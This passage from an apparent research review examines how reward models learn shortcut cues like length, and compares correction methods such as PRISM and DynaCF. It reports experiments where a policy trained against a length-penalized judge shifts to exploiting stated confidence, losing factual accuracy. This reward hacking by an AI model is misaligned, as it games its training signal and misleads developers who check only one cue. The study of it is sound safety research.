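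$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

Here $m$ is the usual margin, and $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut scores and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ means the model needs a larger margin to reach the same loss on pairs whose responses can't be told apart by shortcuts. The other penalty grows with the correlation, across a batch of responses, between the reward $r$ and each shortcut score $\Phi_j$.

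The $K$ term probably has little effect. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, and at that value a pair with a margin of zero gets at most 5% more influence than usual. If PRISM works, the correlation penalty is the more likely reason.

On RewardBench, the PRISM model scored 87.8%, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size was listed at 83.6%. But the Bradley-Terry model's four category scores average 84.7%, so the gain is about three points rather than four. More than half of that gain came from reasoning questions. On RM-Bench overall, PRISM scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best rival listed. On the benchmark's hard pairs, PRISM scored only 46.9%, while one rival, trained on different data, scored 53.0%.

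Ye and colleagues also report that the model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Such correlations measure reliance on shortcuts more directly than benchmark accuracy does, but they can mislead. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a test of another published correction, which cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But among responses to the same prompt, which are what a judge compares, four newer reward models had come to favour shorter responses. For three of them, the new bias was larger than the original.

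The choice of features is another difficulty. PRISM's list of shortcut features includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity. Penalising a judge for agreeing with a helpfulness rating could make it worse at recognising helpful responses. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance.

### When a correction moves the problem

Removing one cue can also make another worse. Max Lamparth and colleagues, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using one of the newer Skywork judges for the reward. They subtracted a penalty for length:

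$$\text{reward} = \text{judge's score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

A token is a word or part of a word. They used three strengths of penalty, with four training runs for each.

| | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Average length in tokens** | 204 | 170 |
| **Average stated confidence** | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| **How well confidence separates right from wrong answers** | 0.72 | 0.65 |
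| **Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA)** | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

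The length penalty worked as intended, and a developer who checked only length would call it a success. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. A simpler possibility is that a policy penalized for length drops hedges and explanations because they take up words, whether or not the judge rewards confidence. Repeating the experiment with a judge whose scores don't depend on confidence would help distinguish the two explanations.

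This experiment does not show why judges learn shortcuts, because it changed the policy's reward and left the judge alone, but it does show that less reliance on one cue is poor evidence of sounder behaviour. The same paper surveyed 30 published works and found that researchers rarely look for stronger evidence. In five of the works, the true quality of responses fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve reported better responses from the trained policy but did not report what happened to a full set of other cues. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true quality.

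### What the results say about the cause

A remedy can work without addressing the cause. A penalty on length will make a judge rely less on length whether that reliance came from the labels, the loss or pretraining. DynaCF and PRISM change the training method, but both may be compensating for a fault in the data. DynaCF is especially close to changing the data, since giving a pair a tenth of its weight is much like removing nine out of ten such pairs.

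The methods also differ in what their developers had to know and what they measured:

| | What changed | What developers must know about the cue | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EnGRICH** | Reward, with human critiques and second chances | Nothing | Benchmark accuracy, quality of critiques |
| **Selective Tie Learning** | Data | An edit that changes the cue but not the quality | Accuracy when the cue points the wrong way |
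| **DynaCF** | Weight of each pair | Rules for editing the cue | Benchmark accuracy, response to edits |
| **PRISM** | Loss | A score for the cue | Benchmark accuracy, correlation with the cue |

The tie experiments are the best evidence for a single cause, because they kept the loss and the model fixed and tested on data with the correlations reversed. But their tasks were artificial, and the researchers had built the correlation into the data, so the data were bound to matter. The EnGRICH experiments used real preferences and came close to changing only the reward, but they also gave the judge extra information from human critiques, as the earlier combined-reward experiment did.

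The explanations may also be compatible. In the set of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy reward does not favor assessing the responses over comparing their lengths. Rewarding sound critiques would favor assessment, and so would adding pairs in which the longer response loses. If either change is enough to prevent the shortcut, no single part of the training setup can be called the cause. It makes more sense to ask how much each part contributes and whether its effect depends on the others.

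### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To answer that, researchers would need to vary the reward, the data and the algorithm in the same study. They could build pairs of responses where they already know which is better, for instance by adding an error to a good response. A language model could then write a long and a short version of each response, and people could check that both versions were equally good. This would let the researchers choose how often the longer response wins without changing anything else.

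Suppose they pick problems on which the judge's sound critiques reach the right verdict about 80% of the time. They could then compare:

- **Data:** the longer response wins 50%, 75% or 85% of the pairs.
- **Reward:** accuracy alone, or accuracy plus a score for the critique.
- **Algorithm:** GRPO with or without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

This gives twelve combinations. In each, the researchers would measure the judge's reliance on length with the conflict-pair test described earlier, using new pairs.

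The setting where length matches 75% of the labels can distinguish between two of the explanations. Assessment is more accurate than length there, so if accuracy rewards favour sound assessment, the judge should learn to assess under either algorithm. By the earlier calculation, however, standard GRPO with very large groups favours length once length matches more than 69% of the labels, while the version without the division favours it only above 80%. If the judge relies on length with the division but not without it, the algorithm is the cause.

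When the longer response wins 85% of pairs, choosing it earns more reward than assessing the responses, so both algorithms should teach the shortcut if the reward is accuracy alone. If the data cause the shortcut, reliance on length should rise with the longer response's share of wins and disappear at 50%. If it remains at 50%, the judge probably learned it in pretraining. If the reward causes the shortcut, scoring the critique should restore sound assessment even on the same pairs, with the longer response winning 85%.

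The critique score adds information, so the experiment needs a control for it. All the judges could first be trained to imitate the same human critiques, so that each has been trained on the same reasons. Some further runs could then score each critique against the reasons for a different pair. If those runs improved as much as the runs with the right reasons, the improvement would not be due to better reasons.

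The number of runs also affects how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose reliance on length varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With five runs per combination, or 60 in all, the average effect of the reward would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The comparison of algorithms at 75% with the accuracy-only reward would use only ten of those runs and have a margin of about 7 points, so detecting a modest effect there would take more runs.

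The researchers should also track other cues and train at least two policies with the judges, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. They should look at the result for each combination of conditions as well as the averages. If scoring the critique helps a lot at 85% and not at all at 50%, the verdict-only reward does harm only when the data contain a shortcut that earns reward, and a developer could fix either the reward or the data.
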